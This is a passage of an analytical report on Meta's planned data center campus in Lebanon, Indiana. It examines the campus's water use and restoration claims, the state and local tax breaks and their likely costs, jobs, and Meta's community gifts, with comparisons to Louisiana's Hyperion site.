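| Full allotment every day | 182.5 million | About 1.1 billion |
| Full allotment for just under half the year | 91 million | 546 million |
| At Meta's usual efficiency | 30–60 million | 190–370 million |

The last row is the most realistic, but it assumes that Lebanon performs like Meta's average site. Meta's Hyperion campus gives a rough check. It will use an average of 1.5 million gallons a day, according to the Center for Water Policy at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee. That is roughly 270 million gallons a year per gigawatt, in the middle of Lebanon's range, if the figure is for Hyperion's original plan of about 2 GW, but only about 110 million if it is for the enlarged 5 GW campus.

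By comparison, Axios (2025) reported that data centers that rely on evaporative cooling can use 1 million to 5 million gallons a day. Inskeep's warning about millions of gallons a day is therefore reasonable for the industry. The finished Lebanon campus could use that much on a very hot day, but its daily average would probably be between 0.5 million and 1 million gallons.

Checking this will be difficult unless Meta or Lebanon Utilities publishes readings for the site, because cities' reports of total water use often do not show how much goes to data centers. *Indiana report details $825 million in data center tax breaks* (Smith and Bonilla Muñiz, 2026) says a state study also raised questions about the industry's water use. State Representative Ed DeLaney said the study exposed gaps in Indiana's ability to judge data centers' environmental effects (*Rep. Ed DeLaney calls for hearing on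 Indiana data center study*, Indianapolis Business Journal, 2026).

### Water used to generate the electricity

Many power plants boil water to drive turbines and use more water for cooling, some of which evaporates. In 2023, U.S. data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons of water directly for cooling and 211 billion indirectly through the electricity they used, according to federal laboratory estimates in the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Legislative Model for Data Centers 2026* (2026).

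The Lebanon campus's indirect water use will depend on which power plants supply its electricity. A modern gas plant with a cooling tower typically evaporates roughly 200 gallons per megawatt-hour. If such plants supplied all the electricity for a campus with 1 GW of total power, they would consume about 1.1 billion to 1.4 billion gallons a year, several times what the campus itself would probably use. Solar and wind farms need very little water, so the clean energy Meta has promised would reduce the total but not eliminate it.

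Saving water on site can increase water use elsewhere. Evaporative cooling uses more water but less energy, according to a white paper from the University of Texas at Austin. A data center that avoids evaporation may therefore need more electricity, and generating it may consume more water. Melissa Scanlan, director of the Center for Water Policy, said closed-loop systems might end up using more water.

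The trade may still be worthwhile for Lebanon, because the power plants are probably elsewhere, where their water use would not strain the city's supply. But Meta promises to restore only the water it consumes "in Lebanon", which appears to exclude the water those plants use.

### What "restoring" water means

Meta restores water by paying for projects that leave more water in a river or aquifer, not by piping it back from the data center. It counts the gain against its own consumption. In New Mexico, for example, it counts 81.5 million gallons a year from a project that sends water to a dry stretch of river, according to Meta's *Advancing Water Stewardship in Our Data Center Communities* (2025).

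In Indiana, Meta is paying Arable to provide irrigation technology to farmers in the Upper Wabash River Basin. If farmers can water their crops more precisely, they can pump less. Meta expects this to restore 200 million gallons a year for ten years. Each year's savings would cover about 7,400 acres with an inch of water.

The saving is hard to measure because it depends on how much the farmers would have pumped otherwise. If they irrigate more land with the water they save, the river gains less. Irrigation is also a small part of water demand in the region, according to The Republic's *North-central water withdrawals in decline, Indiana Finance Authority reports*, so farmers there have less water to save than farmers in a drier state.

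If the project works as planned, its 200 million gallons would more than cover the first phase's water use, even at its full allotment. For the finished campus, that amount would be 18 percent of the maximum but between half and all of the likely use.

The larger problem is that water farmers save in the upper Wabash doesn't add water to Eagle Creek or the other sources that supply the campus. Meta's water will come from Citizens, which draws mostly on the White River and its tributaries, and the White River joins the Wabash only far downstream, in southwestern Indiana. The project would have made more sense if LEAP had used the Wabash pipeline.

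Meta is also restoring part of Deer Creek. A creek of that name runs near the route of Lebanon's new mains, so this project may be closer to the campus. Meta says the project benefits wetlands and pollinators but doesn't give a volume of water.

Meta's promise to restore all the water it consumes in Lebanon has no stated end date. But the ten-year irrigation project, the only one with a published water volume, will probably finish in the mid-2030s, when the campus may have only just reached its full size. Meta has not announced what will replace the project.

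## The tax breaks and what the city and state receive

Meta will pay no state sales tax on its equipment and electricity in Lebanon for at least 35 years, provided it invests $1 billion within the first six years. Lebanon has also agreed to charge no property tax on Meta's servers for 35 years and half the usual tax on its buildings for ten years. In return, the city expected in 2024 to collect about $114.6 million over 15 years from the first phase. No official has published the total value of the breaks, but they are probably worth billions of dollars for a finished campus. Whether Indiana loses that money depends mainly on whether Meta would have come without the breaks.

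### What each break covers

| Tax break | Who grants it | What it covers | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales tax exemption | The state, through the IEDC | Purchases of equipment, software and electricity | 35 to 50 years |
| Building abatement | Lebanon | Half the property tax on buildings | 10 years |
| Equipment abatement | Lebanon | All the property tax on servers and other personal property | 35 years |

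The sales tax exemption and the equipment abatement both originated in a 2019 bill. An early version, the Indiana General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1405* (2019), let cities and counties exempt data center equipment from property tax. It also exempted data centers from state sales tax if their owners invested enough within five years. The minimum ranged from $25 million to more than $150 million, depending on the county's population.

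Indiana now offers data centers a sales tax exemption lasting up to 25 years for investments below $750 million and up to 50 years for larger ones, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Indiana EDC Announces Data Center Sales Tax Exemption Program* (2025). The exemption covers servers as well as electrical, cooling and security equipment, Indiana Public Media reported.

In 2024 Mayor Gentry told the Indianapolis Business Journal that he did not expect "any specific incentives" from the state. He may have meant that the state was not planning anything special for Meta, since the exemption was already open to any data center that invested enough. Meta's Jeffersonville data center also has a 35-year exemption that can be extended to 50, according to Focal News' *Indiana Data Centers Draw Billions in Investment as Report Questions Taxpayer Returns* (2026). Meta therefore had good reason to expect one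 in Lebanon too.

The local tax breaks may not cover the whole campus. Data Center Dynamics described the abatements the council approved in 2024 as being for "the first campus". If that means phase one, Meta will need new council votes to get abatements for later phases, which will give the city another chance to bargain.

### How the exemption can reach 50 years

The Indiana Economic Development Corporation based the length of Meta's sales tax exemption on how much the company invests. After the first $1 billion, Meta gets five more years of exemption for investing another $2.2 billion, and five more for each additional $1.6 billion.

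| Total eligible investment | Deadline | Length of exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 6 years | 35 years |
| $3.2 billion | 17 years | 40 years |
| $4.8 billion | 17 years | 45 years |
| $6.4 billion | 17 years | 50 years |

These steps fit the 2024 plan better than the new $10 billion one. Each $1.6 billion step equals the cost of two $800 million phases, and the full $4.8 billion planned in 2024 would have earned exactly 45 years. The new plan is so far above the top step that Meta could cancel about a third of its announced spending and still get the full 50 years, if all the remaining spending is eligible.

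The 50-year maximum would be even easier to reach if AI chips count as "eligible capital", which the IEDC did not define in its announcement. With chips, the campus would probably cost $25 billion to $38 billion, or about $4 billion to $6 billion for each of six equal phases. If the chips count, two phases would be enough to reach the maximum, and one might come close.

At its original price of $800 million, phase one would fall $200 million short of the $1 billion minimum, so Meta would have to spend more on it or start another phase within six years. Meta can claim the exemption only after it has made the investments, which protects the state if Meta builds nothing but does little to make it finish the campus.

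### Why the length matters

Indiana's sales tax is 7 percent, so the state forgoes $70 million on each $1 billion of exempt purchases. The servers and network equipment in the Lebanon data center would probably cost $17 billion to $26 billion if Meta uses the whole campus for AI. Sales tax on the first full set of equipment would be about $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion.

Whether the exemption lasts 35 years or 50 matters mainly because companies replace servers every few years, as old ones wear out and newer chips do more work with the same power. Each replacement is another large purchase that would normally be taxable. The next table shows the tax forgone on $1 billion of equipment, assuming the price and tax rate stay the same.

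| How often Meta replaces the equipment | Over 35 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every 5 years | $490 million | $700 million |
| Every 10 years | $280 million | $350 million |
| Never | $70 million | $70 million |

The electricity exemption also grows with time. At an assumed price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would save Meta about $26 million to $34 million a year in sales tax on the campus's likely annual use of 5.3 to 7 terawatt-hours. The equipment exemption would save seven to nine times as much, about $240 million a year on average, if Meta replaced $17 billion of equipment every five years.

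The state will get some money back by taxing workers' income, at a rate of about 3 percent. If the roughly 300 permanent employees earned $100,000 each, the state would collect less than $1 million a year from them. Construction workers would add several million dollars a year at the peak. Suppliers, and the shops where workers spend their wages, would generate more tax, but these sums seem unlikely to match the exemption on a campus full of AI chips.

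Some experts are reluctant to call the exemption an incentive, because of how Indiana taxes companies, Indiana Public Media reported. Many economists think sales tax should fall on what consumers buy and not on the tools businesses use, because companies otherwise pass the tax on in their prices. Indiana already exempts manufacturers' production machinery. On this view, servers are a data center's machinery, and exempting them is ordinary tax policy. The argument is reasonable, but many Indiana businesses still pay sales tax on their computers, so data centers do get better treatment.

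### What Lebanon expects to collect

Gentry told the Indianapolis Business Journal that the city expected about $114.6 million from phase one over 15 years in property tax and community impact payments. Data Center Dynamics split the total into more than $80 million of property tax and more than $33 million of impact payments. The roughly $80 million in property tax that WRTV reported for the campus therefore appears to cover only phase one.

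The $33 million is hard to reconcile with the terms of the deal. At $1.5 million a year, one phase would pay $22.5 million over 15 years. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The payments may rise each year. An increase of about 5 percent a year would bring the total to $33 million.
- The forecast may include a second phase. A phase that opened eight years after the first would make seven payments by the end of the period, for a total of 22 payments, or exactly $33 million.
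- The city may have counted other money from Meta as community impact payments.

Neither Meta nor the city has explained the difference. The subheading of the IEDC's announcement lists "$1.5M+", which is some evidence that the payments will rise, but the text below it lists just $1.5 million. If the payments stay flat and only phase one counts, the city would receive about $103 million in total, roughly a tenth less than Gentry's forecast.

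Based on the property tax forecast, the building abatement would save Meta an estimated $40 million. This assumes that the buildings' value stays constant and that Meta pays half the tax for ten years and all of it for the next five. To raise $80 million, Meta would pay $4 million a year for the first ten years and $8 million a year after that, so the abatement would save it $4 million a year for ten years.

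Even with the large tax breaks, the city would collect far more tax from the data center than it could from farmland, as supporters say. Indiana values farmland for tax purposes at a little over $2,000 an acre and caps the tax at 2 percent of that value, so the whole 1,500-acre site would yield very roughly $70,000 a year as farmland.

### What the equipment abatement costs

The equipment abatement is probably worth much more than the one on buildings, because an AI data center's servers cost more than its buildings and are fully exempt. Lebanon did not have a dollar value for the whole package ready when the council approved it, the Indianapolis Business Journal reported.

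Indiana caps property tax on businesses at 3 percent of assessed value, and assessors reduce the value of equipment as it ages. As a rough estimate, if servers had an average assessed value of 40 percent of their price, the tax on each $1 billion of them would be up to $12 million a year. The tax on the $17 billion of equipment in a finished AI campus would be up to about $200 million a year.

The sums can be large. Local abatements for Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, for example, cost St. Joseph County $38 million in property tax in the first half of 2026 alone, Gerber reported. The abatements last more than 30 years.

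Good Jobs First, a group that tracks and often criticizes business subsidies, estimates that the tax breaks in New Carlisle total $8.2 billion, according to Fortune (2026). About half comes from a 50-year break and half from a separate 35-year break on technology and property. Those lengths match the longest breaks available to Meta in Lebanon. Scaling that estimate to Lebanon gives about $3 billion to $4 billion based on planned power, or more than $7 billion based on announced investment. Any total is uncertain and depends heavily on how often each company replaces its servers.

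These amounts are the tax Meta would owe, not the revenue local governments would gain. Indiana limits how much most local governments can raise from property tax each year, so part of the effect of adding valuable new property to the tax rolls is usually a lower tax rate for everyone else. Taxing Meta's servers would therefore have raised public revenue, lowered residents' bills, or done some of both.

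### What the TIF district does

The council also created a tax-increment financing (TIF) district for the project. The district determines how tax revenue is divided and does not reduce Meta's tax bill.

When a city creates a tax increment financing (TIF) district, it records the taxable value of the property there. The county, schools, library and other local bodies keep taxing that original value. Tax on any increase above that value, called the increment, goes into a separate fund controlled by the city's redevelopment commission. The commission can spend the money on roads, pipes and other projects that serve the district, or use it to repay money borrowed for them.

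Suppose the land was originally worth $3 million for tax purposes, and Meta builds $270 million worth of buildings on it. For the first ten years, the 50 percent abatement leaves $135 million of the buildings' value taxable, and that tax goes to the TIF fund. The tax on the original $3 million is still shared out as usual. After ten years, the fund receives the tax on the full $270 million.

This gives Lebanon money for projects that LEAP needs, which supports Gentry's promise that existing residents will not have to pay for them. But it weakens his argument that the campus will keep residents' taxes low. Property in a TIF district does not help lower the general tax rate unless the commission releases some of its value to the ordinary tax rolls. Schools and the county may also have to wait for their share. Early reports of the deal did not specify how Lebanon would spend the TIF money.

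### The proposal to cut tax bills in 2027

Lebanon may use some of Meta's money to cut residents' property taxes. At a council meeting on October 13, 2026, officials proposed using money from a "massive data center" to pay for a large cut in 2027, according to a city notice. The notice gives no amounts, and as of early December, the city had not posted a council decision on its news page.

It is also unclear which payments the city would use. Meta owes a community impact payment only for completed phases, and the first phase will open in late 2027 at the earliest. Unless Meta has agreed to pay early, the money for 2027 must come from another part of the deal.

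The community impact payment would be fairly small if the city divided it among residents. Lebanon has about 17,000 people, so $1.5 million a year comes to about $88 per person. With all six phases complete, Meta would pay $9 million a year, or about $530 per person. The original plan was to spend these payments on parks and other quality-of-life improvements, so using the money for tax relief would leave less for those projects.

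### What the state study found

On December 1, 2026, Indiana released its first detailed study of data center tax breaks. The Indiana Finance Authority wrote the 102-page study with the IEDC, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *State report details $825M in data center tax breaks* (2026). The IEDC was helping to evaluate its own work, since it grants the sales tax exemption and created LEAP.

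Lawmakers had ordered the study earlier in the year through House Bill 1406, a wide-ranging bill (Indiana Legislative Services Agency, 2026). A draft amendment shows that some lawmakers wanted the study to evaluate property, income and sales tax incentives, including their effect on state and local finances (Indiana General Assembly, 2026).

Smith and Bonilla Muñiz reported that Indiana has exempted data center operators from $825 million in sales and use tax since 2019. (Use tax is the equivalent of sales tax on goods bought elsewhere.) Ten data centers have received the exemption, and the total runs to the start of the 2027 fiscal year in July 2026, according to Focal News' *Indiana Data Centers Skirt $825 Million in State Taxes, Report Finds* (2026), an unsigned account of their study.

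At a 7 percent tax rate, $825 million of tax corresponds to about $11.8 billion of purchases. The first full set of AI servers at the Lebanon data center could cost more than that. The cost to the state could therefore grow quickly even if no more data centers came to Indiana.

The two agencies argue that the $825 million is not lost revenue, because the projects would not exist in Indiana without the exemption. They point to jobs and local payments, including $143 million for parks, schools and other public works from Amazon's project in New Carlisle. But they did not calculate how much tax data centers pay or add up the property tax abatements that counties have granted, so their study cannot show whether the state and its communities gain more than they give up. Beck and Cassel (2026) reached the same conclusion about the study's evidence in *Indiana is offering millions in data center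 tax breaks*.

A study paid for by the Data Center Coalition, a national lobbying group, attributed over $327 million in state and local taxes in 2023 to the industry's growth in Indiana, according to News From The States. The $825 million in exemptions averages a little over $110 million a year, so on these figures the state and local governments gained more than the state gave up. But the comparison leaves out local abatements, and 2023 was before most of Indiana's large AI campuses began buying equipment.

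Representative Ed DeLaney, an Indianapolis Democrat who helped bring about the state study, called it "a very good starting point", the Indianapolis Business Journal reported. He said "we're legislating in the dark" until counties and companies release the missing figures. He wants a public hearing and limits on the tax breaks.

Michael Hicks, an economist at Ball State University in Indiana, had predicted the study's main weakness before it came out. He wrote that a study is probably useless if it does not try to measure the effects of data centers, such as changes in local employment and wages. Researchers would need to compare places that got data centers with similar places that did not, and Hicks thought Indiana did not yet have enough variation in where and when companies had built them. The agencies can't be blamed for not measuring the effect, but without that measurement they had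 little basis for claiming that none of the projects would have come without the exemption.

### Whether Meta would have come anyway

Some evidence suggests the tax breaks mattered to Meta. The Indianapolis Business Journal reported in 2024 that Meta's agreement to come to Lebanon was "largely contingent" on the city adopting the incentives. Meta was building in many states and could have gone elsewhere. At least 32 states exempt data centers from sales tax, according to Indiana Public Media, so an Indiana site without an exemption would have been at a disadvantage. On $17 billion of equipment, sales tax would add about $1.2 billion, or nearly 5 percent of the cost of a $25 billion campus.

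NetChoice, a technology industry group, also argues that communities that reject data centers lose the investment and property tax relief to other places, because companies can build almost anywhere with good connections and enough power.

However, a condition in a contract does not prove that Meta would have left without the tax break. Any company would ask for one that other data centers have received, even if it did not need it. DeLaney questioned whether companies would really have stayed away if Indiana had offered them a 90 percent exemption instead of a full one, according to Focal News.

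The best available evidence on the exemption's effect comes from a University of Georgia study, done for Georgia's state auditor, of a similar sales tax exemption there. The study estimated that 70 percent of the state's data centers would have been built without the exemption, according to The Center Square's *30% of Georgia’s data centers traced to 2018 tax break* (2025). Cheap electricity was a much stronger attraction. Companies considered exemptions only after they had shortlisted sites for other reasons, according to The Augusta Press' *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway*.

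That finding is consistent with both sides' arguments. A tax break can decide between two equally good sites, but most breaks would go to companies that had already chosen a site for its power, land or location. LEAP offered Meta 1,500 acres from a single seller near a major city, which is hard to find. But the district was short of water and needed expensive power lines, so Meta may have wanted a tax break to make up for those drawbacks.

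The larger the breaks, the surer officials needed to be that Meta would not come without them. Suppose phase one brings the city about $7 million a year in property tax and impact payments with the breaks. Without them, the total could be about $44 million a year if a sixth of the campus's AI equipment and all of phase one's buildings were fully taxable. Offering the breaks would then make financial sense only if Meta had less than about a 16 percent chance of coming without them. If phase one held only $500 million of ordinary servers, the total without breaks would be about $16 million a year, and that threshold would rise to about 45 percent.

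Both are below Georgia's 70 percent. The comparison is loose, because the Georgia study covered a state sales tax exemption and an average project, while Lebanon was dealing with one company. The calculation also leaves out jobs and other benefits. Still, the local breaks look worthwhile only if officials had strong evidence that Meta would otherwise go elsewhere, and they have not published any.

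In October 2026, the Indiana legislature's fiscal analysts reported that tax abatements for large businesses and data centers may not be effective, and lawmakers argued over the findings (Thorp, 2026, *Report finds tax abatements may not be effective. Republicans aren't so sure*).

In 2026, 28 of the 38 states with data center tax incentives considered reducing or ending them, according to Bloomberg Tax. Governors or governors-elect in all four states bordering Indiana have paused their sales tax exemptions or supported scaling them back, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *As neighboring states sour on data centers, will Indiana cash in?*. If those states follow through, Indiana could offer less and still compete, an advantage Lebanon did not have when it made its deal in 2024.

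### Why other Indiana cities now refuse

In October 2026, Kokomo, a city about 40 miles northeast of Lebanon, announced that Digital Realty wanted to build a 476-acre data center campus there and had accepted that it would receive no local tax abatement. Mayor Tyler Moore told Gerber that officials had "rolled the dice" by offering none. He said residents did not want their taxes to subsidize data centers, and that the projects create too few permanent jobs to justify a subsidy.

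Kokomo expects its campus to bring in $44 million to $55 million a year in property tax once it is complete in 2033. Moore plans to give some of the money to every school district in the county and hopes to end the city's new trash fees. If all six of Lebanon's phases paid as much as the city forecast for the first, they would bring in about $41 million to $46 million a year on average, including the impact payments. Kokomo could collect as much as Lebanon from a site a third the size, but the campuses may differ in power and equipment, and both sets of figures are officials' forecasts.

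Digital Realty's decision is good evidence that a local abatement is not always necessary. It is weaker evidence about the state exemption, because the company can still seek it. Companies had more places to choose from in 2024, before dozens of Indiana counties banned or paused new data centers. Justin Ross, the Indiana University economist, said local officials have realized that they can refuse an abatement and even "ask for more and get it".

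Local governments also need the money more now. A 2025 property tax law, Senate Bill 1, will cost Indiana's cities and counties more than $1.4 billion in revenue by the end of 2028, according to the state's fiscal analysts. St. Joseph County expects to lose $100 million, a major reason Councilman Randy Figg regrets voting for Amazon's abatements.

In September 2026, an Indianapolis city commission granted the developer Sabey tax breaks worth over $240 million for a $4.3 billion data center (Cassel, *City approves $240 million tax break*, 2026). Two months later, a council committee recommended rejecting about $113 million in tax breaks for another developer, DC Blox. The company withdrew its request in early December, days before the full council was due to vote (Indianapolis Business Journal, *East-side data center withdraws $113M tax-abatement request*, 2026). If DC Blox builds its $1.4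 billion project anyway, critics will have another example of a company that did not need the abatement.

### Sharing the state's savings with communities

House Enrolled Act 1210, which Governor Braun signed on March 12, 2026, keeps the state's sales tax exemption but requires data center companies to share the savings with their host communities. This requirement is a small part of the law, which deals mostly with local government finance, the subject listed in the Indiana Legislative Services Agency's *Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026).

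Lawmakers weakened the provision before they passed it. Earlier versions based the payments on both electricity costs and equipment purchases. By February 27, they had reduced the electricity payments and removed the equipment payments, News From The States reported. For a campus like Lebanon, the equipment payments would have been the larger part, because the tax saved on AI servers would be several times the tax saved on electricity.

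Data center companies had opposed the mandatory payments. They argued that they already often negotiate payments with cities and counties, as Meta did in Lebanon, and that a requirement would make Indiana less competitive. A negotiated deal can suit local needs better than a fixed formula, but a small city may not know what to ask for. A legal minimum would have given Lebanon a starting point in 2024.

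Lebanon will not benefit from the new law, because it applies only to data centers approved after June 30, 2026. Meta's payments to the city still depend on the deal the council approved in 2024, unless the two sides agree to change it.

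## Jobs and gifts to the community

Meta expects the finished Lebanon campus to have about 300 permanent jobs, and expects more than 4,000 workers on site at the peak of construction. Neither Meta nor the state has published a requirement to reach those numbers. Meta has also promised local gifts worth at least $20 million over 20 years, roughly half the probable value of the city's tax cut on the first phase's buildings.

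### Who the permanent workers will be

In 2024, officials expected phase one to employ 50 to 80 people and all six phases about 200. Staffing every phase like the first would take 300 to 480 people, so planners probably expected the phases to share some staff. The current figure of 300 equals 30 people per data center building.

A data center needs few workers because most of the work is maintaining and guarding equipment. Meta's *One Year In* (2025) lists electricians, cooling specialists, server and network technicians, engineers, and safety and security experts among the permanent jobs at Hyperion. Lebanon will probably need a similar mix.

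Meta says the Lebanon campus will "support" these jobs, so some could be with contractors rather than with Meta itself. The company has not published the split. Almost all of the construction workers will probably work for contractors such as Turner.

The only published wage for the permanent jobs dates from the 2024 plan. Jessica Schwarz of Boone County's economic development corporation told the council that phase one's 80 workers would earn an average of $36 an hour, WIBC reported. That is about $75,000 a year for full-time work. The state now calls the permanent jobs "high-wage" but gives no figure. The 300 jobs are too few to noticeably affect average pay in the Indianapolis area, though Governor Braun said data centers would lift wages in Indiana.

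### A peak is not a total

The 4,000 construction jobs are a headcount for the busiest period. Crews come and go as the work changes, so many people will work there for only part of the project. A better measure is worker-years, each equal to one person working for a year.

If construction takes ten years and employs an average of 1,000 to 2,000 people, it would provide 10,000 to 20,000 worker-years. The 300 permanent jobs would provide 10,500 worker-years over 35 years, the minimum length of Meta's sales tax exemption. Construction could therefore provide as much work as decades of operation, although few construction workers would get a lasting job.

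Changes to the plan could also affect the peak number of construction workers. At Hyperion, Meta first expected a peak of 5,000 by June 2026. After the July expansion, Louisiana Economic Development put the peak at 7,500.

### Why $33 million per job is not the public cost

Meta's data center will cost about $33 million per permanent job, based on $10 billion and 300 jobs. Eli Lilly's project in the same park will cost $13 billion and create an estimated 1,300 jobs, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal, or $10 million per job.

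| | Meta | Eli Lilly |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $10 billion | $13 billion |
| Permanent jobs | About 300 | About 1,300 |
| Investment per job | $33 million | $10 million |
| Jobs per 100 acres | 20 | About 160 |

These ratios measure capital intensity, or how much a company spends on buildings and equipment per worker. Meta is spending its own money, so a high ratio does not by itself mean that taxpayers are paying a lot. If the campus costs $25 billion to $38 billion with chips, the ratio rises to between $83 million and $127 million per worker, but the number of jobs stays the same and the public does not necessarily pay more.

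The land comparison matters more to Lebanon because LEAP has limited space. Lilly's site will have about eight times as many jobs per acre as Meta's. The city might have gained far more jobs if another manufacturer had wanted Meta's 1,500 acres, but no such company is publicly known, and LEAP was short of water when Meta made its deal.

The public cost per job depends on the tax breaks. If Meta would have come without them, the exemption on its first full set of AI equipment would cost the state at least $1.2 billion, or $4 million per permanent job, not counting replacement equipment or local tax breaks. Supporters can reasonably reply that the project shouldn't be judged by jobs, because Lebanon wanted the campus mainly to expand its tax base.

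Some jobs will be outside the campus, at suppliers and at businesses where workers spend their pay. Louisiana Economic Development expects 1,900 such jobs from Hyperion, in addition to 1,000 permanent jobs at the site. The same ratio would give Lebanon about 570 outside jobs. The Louisiana figure is a forecast by an agency that promotes the project.

### Training workers to build data centers

Meta announced a $115 million training program, America's Workforce Academy, on June 9, 2026. It has pilot programs in Indiana, Louisiana, Ohio and Texas. Indiana Public Media's *Meta starts data center workforce development program in Indiana* (2026) reports that Louisiana would host the first group of trainees.

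The Indiana training center is in Indianapolis. Boone County's economic development corporation recruits for it across central Indiana, according to WIBC's *Meta Chooses Indiana for New $115M AI Workforce Academy*. Trainees need no experience. Meta pays for their tuition, airfare and lodging and gives them a daily stipend. One course teaches basic construction, electrical, mechanical and plumbing skills, and another teaches fiber-optic cable installation. Meta's web page for the program, *America’s Workforce Academy*, lists the courses as four weeks long, although early reports gave five.

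Klemann (2026), in *Inside Meta’s Indianapolis bootcamp for data center technicians*, explained that Meta guarantees the bootcamp's graduates a job with one of its contractors. These jobs are in building data centers, so the program does not directly prepare people for Lebanon's 300 permanent positions.

The training program is also open to people from all 50 states and does not reserve places for local residents. Diana Doukas, a Meta director, told Klemann that "our intent is to place people locally", and Peterson said at the groundbreaking that Meta wants to hire locally, but the company has not published a target for Boone County. Meta says there is a "massive" shortage of skilled construction workers, so it needs the program for its own projects too. It therefore has good reason to continue the training while it is building, but less reason afterward.

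### What construction brought to Richland Parish

The construction of Meta's Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, a Louisiana county of about 20,000 people, shows how building a data center can affect a small community.

Teachers have had the most visible gains. Certified teachers with enough service received bonuses of $50,900 in 2026, and other teachers and staff received up to $17,000, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Teachers Receive Massive Bonuses After Big Tech’s Data Center Comes To Town*. The largest bonus a year earlier was $10,200, and teachers' salaries there range from about $29,000 to $52,000. Superintendent Sheldon Jones said 2026 was the first time in his 30-year career that every teacher the district interviewed was fully certified, according to Meta (2026).

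The bonuses came from a one-cent local sales tax that the parish created in 1968, not from a donation, according to The Next Web's *Meta is giving $1bn to data centre towns*. Meta's first sales tax payment was $22.4 million, and about half went to the school board. The whole parish had collected only $21.3 million in sales and use tax in the year to July 2025, according to Richland Today's *Meta site impact felt in Richland Parish*.

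That money will probably shrink when construction ends. The original schedule ran through 2030, according to Louisiana Economic Development, though the expansion could extend it. The money also has limited uses. Richland Parish School Board (2026) told voters that it has only two taxes for running and maintaining its schools, including books, repairs and utility bills. Both are up for renewal on December 12, 2026, so the district still needs voters' approval to fund its classrooms even though it can pay $50,000 bonuses.

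Businesses have also benefited. Meta says it has awarded more than $1.6 billion in contracts to Louisiana companies. Richland Today reported that sales at one store near the site more than tripled and that its manager could not hire enough staff. The owner of a charter bus company said most of its drivers at the site earn over $80,000, in a region where the median income is $42,000. Meta selected all of these examples except the store for its announcement, but the tax receipts show that spending in the parish rose sharply.

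Other residents have paid for the boom through higher housing costs. The median home price rose from about $105,000 in November 2024 to about $295,000 in May 2026, according to Moneywise's *Some Louisiana teachers are getting $50,000 bonuses*. Few homes sell in a parish this small, so a few expensive sales can distort the median, but other reports also describe pressure on housing. Richland Today found that speculators paid 20 to 30 times earlier prices for land, and RV parks and "man camps" opened for construction workers. Stan (2026) wrote in *Meta’s Hyperion data centre hits $50bn and splits a town* that the project was pushing some families out of their homes. Car crashes on roads near the site rose by more than 600 percent, according to NPR figures that Moneywise cited.

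It is much harder to find out who got the jobs. On August 12, 2026, Louisiana's utility regulators sided with Meta in the subpoena dispute, so the company did not have to hand over its job figures, according to WRKF's *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (2026). The vote was 3–1. Jean-Paul Coussan, who voted with the majority, pointed out that news outlets had already reported the expected job numbers, according to Louisiana Radio Network.

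Those forecasts do not show whom Meta's contractors hired or where the workers came from. Mahoney (2026), in *Meta's Data Center Will Be the Biggest in the U.S*, reported that residents of two nearby majority-Black towns fear the jobs are not reaching them. Contracts with Louisiana companies do not show whether residents are getting the jobs, because those companies can hire workers from elsewhere.

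### Which of these effects could reach Lebanon

Lebanon's teachers are unlikely to get similar bonuses, because Indiana's cities and counties cannot charge a general sales tax like Richland's 1968 tax. Indiana counties do tax income, but workers generally pay the county where they live, and many will commute from other counties.

Lebanon will get money mainly from property tax and the community impact payments, which will grow as Meta completes buildings. Richland got a large sum early and may soon lose much of it, whereas Lebanon should get less during construction but a steadier income afterward. The redevelopment commission, not the schools, will control much of the new property tax.

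A housing shock as severe as Richland's is also unlikely. The Indianapolis metropolitan area has more than two million people, so many construction workers can live at home or rent in a much larger market. Still, Lilly is building in LEAP at the same time, and Lebanon's water shortage has already delayed new housing. Rents near the site could rise if demand grows faster than the city can add homes.

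The disadvantage of being close to Indianapolis is that more of the jobs, wages and contracts will go to people outside Lebanon. Hyperion's 1,000 permanent jobs equal one for every 20 residents of Richland Parish. Lebanon's 300 equal one for every 57 city residents, and commuters will fill some of them.

Neighbors of Meta's Jeffersonville site complained about construction noise, bright lights and traffic, and the city council there passed a one-year moratorium on new data centers in August 2026, Mirror Indy reported. Heavy traffic is the effect most likely to recur in Lebanon, because thousands of workers will have to reach one site by road. Boone County's commissioners had approved their own one-year moratorium in June to study the effects of data centers, after Meta had started building in Lebanon.

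### Meta's gifts

Meta's largest defined gift is $1 million a year for 20 years to help struggling families with their energy bills. It could provide $500 a year to 2,000 households. With inflation of 2.5 percent a year, the last payment would buy almost 40 percent less than the first. The gift does not limit what the cooperative can charge these families.

| Gift | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
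| Help with energy bills | $20 million | $1 million a year for 20 years, through the Boone REMC Community Fund |
| Emergency help with water bills | Not public | Through The Caring Center |
| School career program | $100,000 | Career exploration and work-based learning in three school districts |
| Preschool Access Fund | $300,000 | Announced October 1, 2026 |
| Community Action Grants | No figure for Boone County | Annual grants to schools, nonprofits and community organizations |
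| America's Workforce Academy | $115 million | Shared by four pilot locations |
| Future Is For Everyone Fund | $1 billion | Shared by Meta's U.S. data center communities; Lebanon's part not public |

Kelly reports the $100,000 for the career program, and the City of Lebanon reports the preschool gift in a news item. The Community Action Grants are usually small. Meta (2026) says it has given more than $94 million to 3,700 projects worldwide, an average of about $25,000 each.

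Zuckerberg announced the Future Is For Everyone Fund in August 2026. Meta has not promised to divide the money equally among its 27 U.S. data centers, but an equal split would give each about $37 million, more than all the other gifts to Lebanon with stated amounts combined. Meta also has not said how many years the money must last. The Next Web noted that the announcement left out who would choose the projects and who would audit the spending.

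A Meta manager told Gerber that the company would design programs with each community and share more details soon. It is unclear whether the preschool gift came from the fund.

In October, Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft promised skeptical communities more money and less secrecy. *'It's impossible to build without them'* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Sam Burleigh, who helped start a residents' group in rural Pennsylvania, calling such commitments "propaganda".

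### Which promises are binding

The community impact payments for completed phases are among Meta's firmest promises to Lebanon because they are part of the deal that gave Meta its tax breaks from the city. The agreement with Boone Power is also a contract, but its terms are not public.

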